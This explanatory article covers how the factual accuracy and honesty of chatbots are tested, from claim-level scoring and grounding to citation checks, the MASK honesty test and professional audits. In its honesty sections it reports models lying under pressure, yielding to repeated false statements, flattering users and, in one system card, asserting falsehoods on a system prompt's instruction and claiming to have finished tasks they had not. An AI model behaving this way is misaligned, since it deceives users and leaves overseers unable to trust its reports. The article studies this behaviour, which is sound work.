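A claim taken out of its sentence can lose a negation, a quantity, a hedge or the name of the person who made it. In one sentence from Wang and colleagues' data, a theory of fatigue "attempts to explain" how the brain regulates exercise. The matching claim, that the theory "explains" this, is labeled "supported". A sports scientist who doubts the theory would accept the original sentence but reject the claim.

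It is hard to tell how often this happens, but one check found few errors. Two of the researchers on Bouchard and colleagues' study read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had split from 15 answers. Only one claim misreported the answer. Another 13, or 3.2%, were accurate but could not be understood alone, a problem that usually arises in the second step. The splitter also missed three claims. The sample was small, and the researchers were checking their own method. The answers were also biographies and encyclopaedia-style facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, which contain few of the hedges and attributions that splitting tends to damage. A legal opinion or a review of medical evidence would be a harder test.

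Wang and colleagues' remedy, ElementCheck, avoids splitting sentences where it can. It first rewrites each checkable sentence to stand alone, then lists the pairs of things the sentence connects, such as "Marie Curie" and "Nobel Prize in Physics". If the pairs form a single connected network with no two items more than three links apart, the program treats the sentence as simple and checks it whole. Otherwise, it checks each pair separately, using the full sentence as context. It treats the sentence as refuted if any pair is refuted. If some pairs remain undecided, it writes a new claim around them, searches again and checks that claim.

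Wang and colleagues tested it on answers whose claims people had already checked, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They compared the systems on the 2,468 sentences that all three could score. Because most sentences were supported, a system that approved everything would look accurate, so they used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on supported sentences and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

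| System | Three labels (supported, refuted, not enough evidence) | Two labels (supported or not) |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 57.1% | 73.8% |
| VeriScore | 51.8% | 74.4% |
| FastFact (a cheaper system that searches less) | 48.0% | 65.1% |

Random guessing would score about 33% with three labels and 50% with two. ElementCheck's five-point lead over VeriScore with three labels is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from two to nine points, but the small difference with two labels is not. A precision score needs only two labels, so for that purpose ElementCheck is no more accurate than VeriScore.

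The results also don't prove that splitting causes the problem. Wang and colleagues also tried DnDScore, an earlier method that splits sentences but restores the context of each claim. Given the same sentences as ElementCheck, it did better on three labels (54.1% against 51.1% on average over five groups of questions) and equally well on two. Splitting that restores context may work as well as not splitting, though it takes more steps.

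### Trivial claims and vital ones

A splitter can also extract trivial claims. The Curie paragraph implies that Marie Curie was a person, that she was a scientist, that Warsaw is a city and that Becquerel was a man. Adding these four claims would raise the paragraph's precision from 6/8 (75%) to 10/12 (83%), though the text is unchanged. A model could raise its score in the same way by stating such facts outright. One way to prevent this is to keep only claims that are informative and do not repeat each other, as a 2025 method called CORE does.

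Even when every claim is worth checking, counting them equally can hide the most important error. Suppose a model is asked which tribe Geronimo belonged to and writes a paragraph that calls him Sioux (he was Apache) but gets 20 other claims right. The paragraph would score 95% even though it answers the question incorrectly.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how badly this distorts scores. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions, and then had it make two altered copies of each answer. In one copy it removed the most important piece of information, and in the other it falsified it, changing as little as possible of the rest. GPT-4o also sorted the claims in every answer into vital, okay and less important, judging only what the question asked for and not whether the claim was true.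 These are the results for questions with a single answer, such as the one about Geronimo:

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (all claims) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Share of vital points from reference documents that the answer covers | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

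FActScore fell by only six points when the answer to the question was false. The answers contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers the score by between four and five points, which accounts for most of the drop. Only about four of the 22 claims were vital, so the same false claim lowers precision on vital claims by over 20 points.

Removing the key fact had no effect on either kind of precision, because precision is calculated only from the claims an answer makes. A scorer needs an independent list of what the answer should contain to detect an omission. Wanner and colleagues drew up such lists from reference documents, and coverage of the vital points fell by nearly half when the key fact was missing. For questions that have a definite answer, this measures recall better than K does, because it checks for particular facts and not just a sufficient number of them.

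The strictest measure, in the last row, caught nine in ten of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals. Some of those originals contained real errors, but the study does not separate these from false alarms. GPT-4o wrote the answers, falsified them, labelled the vital claims and graded the results, so a user might well disagree about which claims are vital. The weighting helped much less on open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington". When the key fact was false, precision on vital claims fell from 82.7% to 75.4%, while FActScore fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. A biography has no agreed key fact, and GPT-4o labelled 11 of every 29 claims as vital.

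Wanner and colleagues also tried weighting each claim by its rank, but did not recommend it because it assumes that each claim matters strictly more than the next. They leave open where better weights should come from. For a test on a single subject, the tester can decide by hand how much each claim matters, as in the paracetamol rubric, where a reply that gave too high a dose failed whatever else it contained.

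Scoring can also be too strict. In the image questions of the FACTS suite, people write a rubric of essential and non-essential facts, and a reply passes only if it covers the essential ones and contradicts nothing. Cheng and colleagues describe a reply about a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet. It covered all four essential facts, including the two yellow letters that spell "HI", but failed because it described the artist's name as white text inside the mural when it was black text below it. Most people who wanted to know what was in the picture would disagree with that verdict, though an art cataloguer might agree.

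### Evidence too thin to decide

Automated checkers usually read the short extracts a search engine displays under each result, not the pages themselves. An extract may show that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903 but end before the names of the other winners. The checker then has to choose between "supported" and "not enough evidence" based on half a sentence.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became a less accurate checker when given more evidence. Its balanced accuracy on two labels fell from 55.3% when it checked every sentence against ten extracts to 53.9% with twenty extracts and 51.1% with passages from full web pages, presumably because the additional text was mostly irrelevant. With ten extracts, it caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Its plain accuracy was still 79%, but labelling every sentence as supported would have scored about 82%, the share of sentences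 in the collection that were supported.

A second search aimed at the doubtful part of the sentence did help. With ten extracts and this step, balanced accuracy rose to 70.5% and the checker caught 52% of the unsupported sentences. But it also wrongly rejected 11% of the supported sentences, up from about 5%.

Checkers also differ in how they treat a sentence when the evidence is inconclusive. GPT-4o-mini tends to accept the sentence, while GPT-5.1 more often labels the evidence insufficient. In the full ElementCheck system, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87% of the supported sentences and 44% of the unsupported ones, while GPT-5.1 accepted 67% and 20%. For a set of answers in which 82% of the sentences are supported, GPT-4o-mini would give a precision of about 79% and GPT-5.1 about 58%. GPT-4o-mini's figure is closer to the true 82%, but only because the unsupported sentences it accepts nearly offset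 the supported ones it rejects. GPT-5.1 would be more useful for finding unsupported sentences, because it accepts fewer of them.

False claims are the hardest to identify. When a sentence was false rather than unsupported, ElementCheck labelled it "refuted" only about a quarter of the time with either model. Direct checking did worse, at 15% with GPT-4o-mini and 20% with GPT-5.1. Counting "refuted" claims therefore probably understates how many falsehoods an answer contains.

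### True claims that mislead together

Suppose an answer about a town contains two true sentences: "The council raised parking charges in March. Three shops on the high street closed in April." A claim-by-claim check would give the answer 100%, but most readers would conclude that the charges closed the shops. If all three owners had announced their retirement in January, the answer would have misled those readers.

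Splitting causes this problem because the misleading part lies in the connection between claims, and checking each claim separately misses it. Checking whole sentences helps only if the connection is within a single sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly covers causal inferences and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

A tester can also have a person or a grader model write down what a reader would conclude from the whole passage, and score that conclusion as one more claim. In the example, the claim would be "Higher parking charges caused three shops to close", and the evidence would refute it. This step takes judgement because readers draw different conclusions. One way to weight those conclusions would be Evans and colleagues' method for ambiguous statements. None of the scoring systems described here includes such a step.

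### Answers that must rest on a document

Often the user supplies the source. Someone who uploads a lease and asks about the notice period wants to know what the lease says, so the answer's correctness depends on the document rather than on facts about the world.

The Grounding part of the FACTS suite tests this by using grader models to compare each reply with the document. The suite uses version 2, which has better graders than the original. Cheng and colleagues require a reply to be fully grounded in the document, and the score is the percentage of replies that the graders accept as accurate.

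This is much stricter than a precision score. If replies contain 20 claims each, and every claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, only 67% of replies will have all their claims supported. At 95% per claim, only 36% will. On the same assumptions, the December 2025 Grounding scores of Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) and o3 (36.2%) would correspond to about one unsupported claim in 50 and one in 20, respectively. The conversion is rough because real errors cluster and replies vary in length, but it shows that a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the sentences are invented.

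A claim can be supported by its source but false, or true but unsupported by its source. Suppose a user uploads a leaflet that gives a limit of 4 grams of paracetamol a day, but the manufacturer has lowered the limit to 3 grams since the leaflet was printed.

| Claim in the reply | Grounded in the leaflet? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Each tablet contains 500 milligrams." | Yes | Yes |
| "The limit is 4 grams a day." | Yes | No |
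| "The limit is 3 grams a day." | No | Yes |
| "The limit is 5 grams a day." | No | No |

A grounding test would accept the second claim and reject the third, although the third is the one a patient needs. The best reply would give the leaflet's figure and add, with a source, that the manufacturer has since lowered it. A strict grader might fail that reply too, since the leaflet doesn't mention the change. Grounding scores are therefore good evidence of how a model will handle a lease or meeting minutes, where outside information is usually unwelcome, but weaker evidence of how it will handle a document that may be wrong or out of date.

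This may help to explain why newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on questions answered from memory but scored five points lower on Grounding, where the older model led the table with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6% on Grounding and its successor, GPT-5.1, scored 50.0%. A model that has learned more facts has more to add to a document, and Grounding penalizes true additions as well as false ones. The published scores do not separate true additions from false ones, so this explanation is a guess.

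### Checking citations

AI search engines and research tools find documents and cite them in their answers. A citation tells the reader where to check a claim, so it can fail even when the claim is true.

*Does the source exist?* The tester opens the link or looks up the title, and checks that the author and date match. A model working from memory can make up a plausible reference, and lawyers have submitted such references to courts, as a later section describes. Software can do most of this check, but a dead link may have led to a real page that has since been removed.

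Checking whether a source supports a claim is a grounding test with one claim and one source. A page about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes exists and is relevant, but it does not support a sentence about her chess games. Partial support is common, as when a page confirms a prize but not the year. The tester has to decide in advance whether partial support counts, and whether two sources that each support half of a claim together count as full support.

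A tool could pass the first two checks by citing only what is easy to cite, so the tester also checks whether the claims that need a source have one. These are the claims a reader would want to verify, which leaves out common knowledge and the user's own words.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims that need a source. Eight have one citation each and two have none. Of the eight cited sources, one does not exist, two exist but don't support the claim, and five support it.

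| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that exist | 7/8 | 88% |
| Citations that support their claim (citation precision) | 5/8 | 63% |
| Claims needing a source that have a supporting one (citation recall) | 5/10 | 50% |

A company could truthfully advertise this tool as 88% accurate in its citations, even though a reader could use them to verify only half of the claims. None of the three figures shows how many of the ten claims are true. All ten might be true, including the five that the reader can't verify, or the five supported claims might repeat mistakes in their sources. Testers who want to find both unsupported claims and false ones have to check each claim twice, once against the source it cites and once against independent evidence.

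The two checks also treat some sentences differently. In Wang and colleagues' data, the claim that "studies show" a glucose mouth rinse delays fatigue counts as supported, because a search finds evidence for it. A citation check would fail the same claim because it mentions studies without naming any. The reverse can happen when an answer reports somebody's opinion. In the same data, the claim that the sports scientist Ross Tucker thinks a certain theory oversimplifies fatigue is labelled "not enough evidence", but it would pass a citation check if the answer linked to the article in which he argued this.

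Research tools need to find the right answer and write only what their sources support. A single accuracy score can hide how well they do each. The December 2025 FACTS scores for Search and Grounding measure something close to these two abilities, though on different questions. They do not grade citations themselves, and the models listed are now old.

| Model | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
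| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 54.7% |
| o3 | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 74.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 74.2% |

Grok 4, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were within a point of each other at finding answers, but their Grounding scores ranged from 36% to 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst of the five models at finding answers and the best at keeping to a document. Someone choosing a research tool only by how often it gets the answer right would have had no reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to o3. A later section covers whether readers open the sources and how the presence of citations affects their trust.

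## Testing whether a model keeps to the truth under pressure

The tests described so far mostly ask plain questions. Outside a test, the prompt often favours one answer, because a company's instructions call for it or the user has already stated it. A model that answers "Austin" when simply asked for the capital of Texas may answer "Houston" if the prompt favours that answer. The model's output depends on everything in the prompt, and its training may have rewarded following instructions and agreeing with users as well as being right.

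| Source of pressure | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A company's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) tell the model to promote Houston as the state capital |
| The user's opinion | "I'm sure it's Houston. Don't you agree?" |
| A false premise | "Where in Houston does the Texas legislature meet?" |
| Repetition | "The capital of Texas is Houston", fifty times in one conversation |

To check whether a wrong answer comes from pressure or from a lack of knowledge, the tester asks the same question with and without the pressure. If the model reliably answers "Austin" without it and "Houston" with it, the pressure caused the error.

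### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early and influential test, examined a milder pressure, the popularity of a mistake. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that coughing can help. The paper calls such answers *imitative falsehoods*, because the model gives a high probability to a mistake that is common in its training text. A model that learns this text better can give more of these false answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

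Lin and colleagues scored truthfulness separately from informativeness. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% for truthfulness. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of their answers were both truthful and informative.

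Those scores are out of date, and the test is a poor measure of current models. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by discarding any that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the test targets the weaknesses of one old model. Outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, which makes differences between very high scores hard to interpret. The questions have also been public since 2021. Ren and colleagues note that later, larger models score better, and they regard the test as mostly a measure of knowledge. Each question appears under only one condition, so the test can't show whether a model that repeats a misconception would have answered correctly in other circumstances.

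### The MASK procedure

MASK, the honesty test that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, adds the missing comparison. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a statement with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

1. *Apply pressure.* The prompt might make the model the spokesperson for a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty, and have a journalist ask about the rate.
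2. *Establish the belief.* The tester asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no statements, two indirect questions follow. If the answers conflict, the tester records no belief.
3. *Reduce each reply to a value.* A grader model records whether the reply puts the rate above 5%, below it, or neither.
4. *Compare the values.* A mismatch between the pressured reply and the belief counts as a lie. A mismatch between the belief and the known answer counts as an inaccuracy.

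The pressure must not give the model a reason to change its mind. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that claim new evidence, along with obvious fiction and matters of opinion. These are some of their results from 2025:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
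| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Under pressure, Grok 2 contradicted its own neutral answers on most of the examples, although those neutral answers were usually accurate. An ordinary quiz would not have revealed this because its questions apply no pressure.

The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief count the same as honest answers. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%, mainly because Llama seldom has a consistent belief to contradict. When only honest answers and lies are counted, Claude was honest in 64% of examples and Llama in 51%.

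This also affects the finding that models trained with more computation had lower honesty scores, a correlation of −0.60. The correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples where the model had no belief. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any run. The results are good evidence that larger models were not more honest, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

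A single run also understates the share of examples on which a model can be pressured into lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once in ten runs on 42.1% of the examples.

### Whether consistent answers show belief

If a model answers consistently, that is only weak evidence that it believes its answers. A program that looked up the poverty rate in a table would answer every neutral question the same way, and few people would say it believes anything. Asking almost the same question three times is also a weak check.

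Ren and colleagues reply that models also use facts in related tasks, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it used the location of Dallas to name a state capital. They also asked GPT-4o to step out of its role and judge its earlier replies. Its judgements matched the test's labels in 83.6% of the cases the test had marked as honest or lies. But this check is not fully independent of the test, because without the pressure the follow-up is another neutral question about the same fact. A model should usually answer such questions the same way whether or not it believes the answer.

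MASK can rule out ignorance as the reason for a false answer without settling what it means for a model to believe something. If a model puts the poverty rate above 5% in every neutral conversation but below 5% when it speaks for the politician, it could have given the right answer and didn't. A lie also requires an intention to mislead, which Ren and colleagues build into the scenarios but do not check for in the model. The result therefore reliably shows that pressure changed what the model asserted, but saying that the model lied is an interpretation.

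### What recent system cards report

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called *system cards*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the earlier Claude models released since Mythos Preview, in a test using 904 public prompts. Fable 5.1 probably has the same weakness because it is the same model with stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, though Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1.

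The decline came from prompts in which the system prompt steered the model towards a falsehood. Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning included that the claim was false, but it complied partly because it judged the response to be "low-harm". This is more direct evidence that the model had the truth available than consistent answers are. It is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can differ from its actual computation, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it calculated a cosine.

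The harm may also be greater than the model assumed. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people believed conspiracy theories more after talking to a version of GPT-4o that argued for them. A corrective conversation reversed the effect, but a reader of a fake moon-landing article may never have one.

The same card also reports improvements. In an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, Mythos 5.1 was less *sycophantic* than earlier models, meaning that it gave less unprompted praise and agreement. It also claimed less often to have finished tasks that it hadn't. These findings are compatible with the MASK result, because a model can flatter users less while following a company's instructions to assert something false more often. The MASK result matters more to someone using a chatbot through another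 company's website, since that company writes the system prompt.

### Questions with a false premise

A question can also rest on a false premise. If a tester asks "Where in Houston does the Texas legislature meet?", the model should reply that the legislature meets in Austin. The tester counts how often the model rejects the premise. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these rates aren't comparable with those in its earlier cards.

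A model may fail a question with a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false. The tester should separately ask a direct question, such as "Where does the Texas legislature meet?", and count the false-premise question only if the model answers the direct one correctly.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes its three kinds of prompt: neutral questions, leading questions that assume the claim is true, and malicious requests meant to get around a model's safeguards. The article reports that the overall rate of false information had risen from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, based on only ten claims. An overall rate that mixes these prompts is a poor estimate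 of what an ordinary user would see. It also doesn't show the effect of pressure, which would require comparing the rates for leading and neutral questions.

### Users who insist

Even a mild statement of opinion can change a model's answer. AIhub (2024) reported research in which GPT-3 was more likely to agree with a false statement if the user put "I think" in front of it. More recent models can do much better on familiar subjects. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and every model rejected all eleven myths, even when the prompt came from a "convinced believer", though the replies to the believer were harder to read.

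Vaccine myths are an easy case because so many people have published rebuttals. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test on less familiar material: details of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. The researchers had each model write true and false statements, check them, and then respond to a user who pushed back. The model's own check serves as the neutral condition for comparison. According to one researcher's account in Stuff (2026), Claude resisted the pressure best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

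In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated some as many as 50 times in one conversation. Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but had accepted 18 by the fiftieth repetition. In 34 of 100 conversations, it rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again.

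| Model | Share of replies affirming a false statement under repetition |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | Between the two extremes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.08% |

If every statement had been repeated 50 times, 0.08% would be 4 replies in 5,000. All seven models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, though the pattern may last longer. In *Study*, the university's report, Kelley says that all seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Four of them corrected all their mistaken replies when the researchers showed them those replies again in a new conversation, so their errors came from the original conversation and not from a lack of knowledge.

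The same study rated DeepSeek the most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Its ranking may therefore reflect the difficulty of scoring those answers as much as a tendency to give in.

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on all these tests but would be useless to a user correcting a real mistake. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, therefore test models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It would have got some of the other questions wrong anyway, so the effect of persuasion is the drop from its score without persuasion.

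### Agreement with research hypotheses

A model may also favour "true" when nobody is pressing it to agree. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research articles was true or false. They marked a reply correct if it matched the article's finding. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in 2025, up from 76.5% for GPT-3.5 in 2024. But when the research had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini correctly answered "false" only 16.4% of the time.

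Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for guessing. A coin toss would be right half the time, so they calculate (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 60%. They call this barely a D, and Washington State University used the grade in its headline, *AI gets a D*.

The coin toss is the wrong comparison, because most of the hypotheses were supported. Cicek and colleagues don't report how many, but the two accuracy figures use the same scoring and so set a minimum. If *s* is the share of supported hypotheses and *a* is the accuracy on them, then

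0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since *a* can't exceed 1, *s* must be at least (0.80 − 0.164)/(1 − 0.164) = 0.76. A program that always answered "true" would therefore score at least 76%, and would beat GPT-5 mini if more than 80% of the hypotheses were supported.

The 60% figure therefore overstates how well the model did. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the actual mix of answers, would be at most about 0.23. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight, would be at most 58%.

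Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is strongly predisposed to confirm the statements it receives. But their results could also reflect which hypotheses get published. Journals mostly publish hypotheses that were supported, so a forecaster who knew only that would answer "true" every time. A tester could separate the two explanations by also asking about the opposite of each hypothesis. A model that called both "emotional advertising increases sales" and "emotional advertising does not increase sales" true would be agreeing with whatever it was given.

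The researchers advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. This would expose some errors, because GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and gave inconsistent answers on 13.2%. But it was wrong all ten times on the other 13.9%, or about 100 hypotheses, and repeating those questions would have given a manager no sign of a mistake.

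## Judging answers by the standards of a profession

A journalist who prints a true claim without a source has done the job badly, and so has a financial adviser who explains a tax rule correctly but leaves out the deadline. Testers have graded chatbots by the professional rules of news, medicine, law and finance. Each test produces a percentage, but the percentages are not comparable because the testers define failure too differently.

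### News: significant issues and wrong answers

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a large test of news answers. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the replies between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 of their journalists marked 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one.

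The journalists judged five things:

- *Accuracy*, including the accuracy of direct quotes
- *Sourcing*, or whether the cited sources support the claims
- *Opinion and fact*, or whether the reply keeps them apart
- *Editorialisation*, or whether the reply attributes opinions to a broadcaster that its reporting did not contain
- *Context*, or whether a non-expert would get enough information to understand the answer

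For each one, a reply could have no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. For example, ChatGPT told a BBC journalist that the police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but they had reopened it during his appeal. Most readers would hardly notice the error, but the journalist called it unfair to the police and expected it to lead to an editorial complaint.

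The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies, but only 20% had a significant accuracy issue. Another 25%, more than half of the flagged replies, had significant issues only in other areas, most often sourcing. *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds* (Tsimitakis, 2025) described the full 45% as accuracy issues. Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* carried the label "AI news wrong half the time", although the article itself gave the breakdown correctly.

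The difference matters most for Gemini. These percentages come from the counts the EBU and BBC published for each assistant, with the accuracy of quotes left out:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

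Gemini had by far the most replies with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual error. Its replies often gave no source or one that did not support the claim, which is a serious fault to a journalist and to any reader who wants to check the claim. But someone who read "76%" as the share of Gemini's replies that were factually wrong would have ranked the assistants almost backwards on factual accuracy.

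The journalists rated only 50% of the replies completely accurate. Another 31% had minor inaccuracies that would not mislead a reader, and 17% had significant ones. The claim "wrong half the time" therefore does not follow from the 45%, but it is defensible if minor inaccuracies count as errors.

Some features of the test could have affected the scores. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would type. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Pope Francis, who had died the month before, and cited Wikipedia's page about Yle. The instruction may well have prompted that citation. Project teams also rechecked every significant issue the journalists reported, which would remove issues reported in error but not find ones the journalists had missed. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since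 they used the report to call for more control over how AI companies use their work.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC replies with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that chance could explain. The first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

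The EBU and BBC do not appear to have published a later round. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish research organisation repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026.

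Newer tests using other methods found more varied results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the most sensitive civic subjects. But some answers presented old figures as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots that found weaker performance on Hindi news. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, even though five of the six BBC services in the test publish in other languages.

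### Health: adding and subtracting points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, allows a good reply to make up for a fault. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something a reply should do, and as little as −10 if it describes something a reply should avoid. A grader model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score for a conversation is

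score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 68 and has had a tight chest for an hour. What should he take?" A small rubric for this message might look as follows. (The example is invented. Anyone in this situation should call an ambulance.)

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Met | Met | Not met |
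| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +5 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Asks about breathing and fainting | +3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Uses plain words | +2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Suggests taking a relative's heart tablets | −8 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | 12/20 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

Reply A, which is curt but safe, gets the same score as Reply B, which is thorough but gives dangerous advice. Reply C still gets half marks, although it suggests booking an appointment next week, which could kill the father. Raising the penalty for the tablets to the maximum of 10 points would lower B only to 50%. A single penalty matters less in a longer rubric. If the rubric has 50 positive points, one penalty can lower a reply's score by at most 20 percentage points.

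A HealthBench score is therefore not the share of replies that are safe to follow. At launch, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 60%, and GPT-4o had 32%, though both models are now old. The 60% could come from replies that all missed a few desirable details or from a mixture of excellent replies and harmful ones. To tell which, a reader would need to know how often replies met the negative criteria.

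Physicians sometimes disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. When OpenAI had physicians mark some of the same replies as its grader model, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring only to the extent that the physicians agreed. HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version of the test, uses only criteria that several physicians considered important. Its marks are easier to defend, but it leaves out much of what is specific to each patient.

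Other audits of medical answers are narrower. In the study of vaccine myths described earlier, the models rejected all eleven myths, which is a perfect score if endorsing a falsehood is the only failure counted. Under a physician's rubric, the same replies could still lose points for not asking about a child's age or allergies, or for using language that a worried parent would struggle to read.

Small audits can also provide little evidence about any one profession. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights. That is an average of ten questions per subject, so a single answer could change a tool's health score by about ten percentage points.

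### Law: one invention cancels the credit

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, takes the opposite approach in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). It tests *agents*, which are models that can open files, write documents and work through many steps. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, in which an agent must review the contracts of a company about to be bought for $458 million, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and draft a memorandum for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that the test's designers planted in the documents. An agent completes the task only if it meets all 57.

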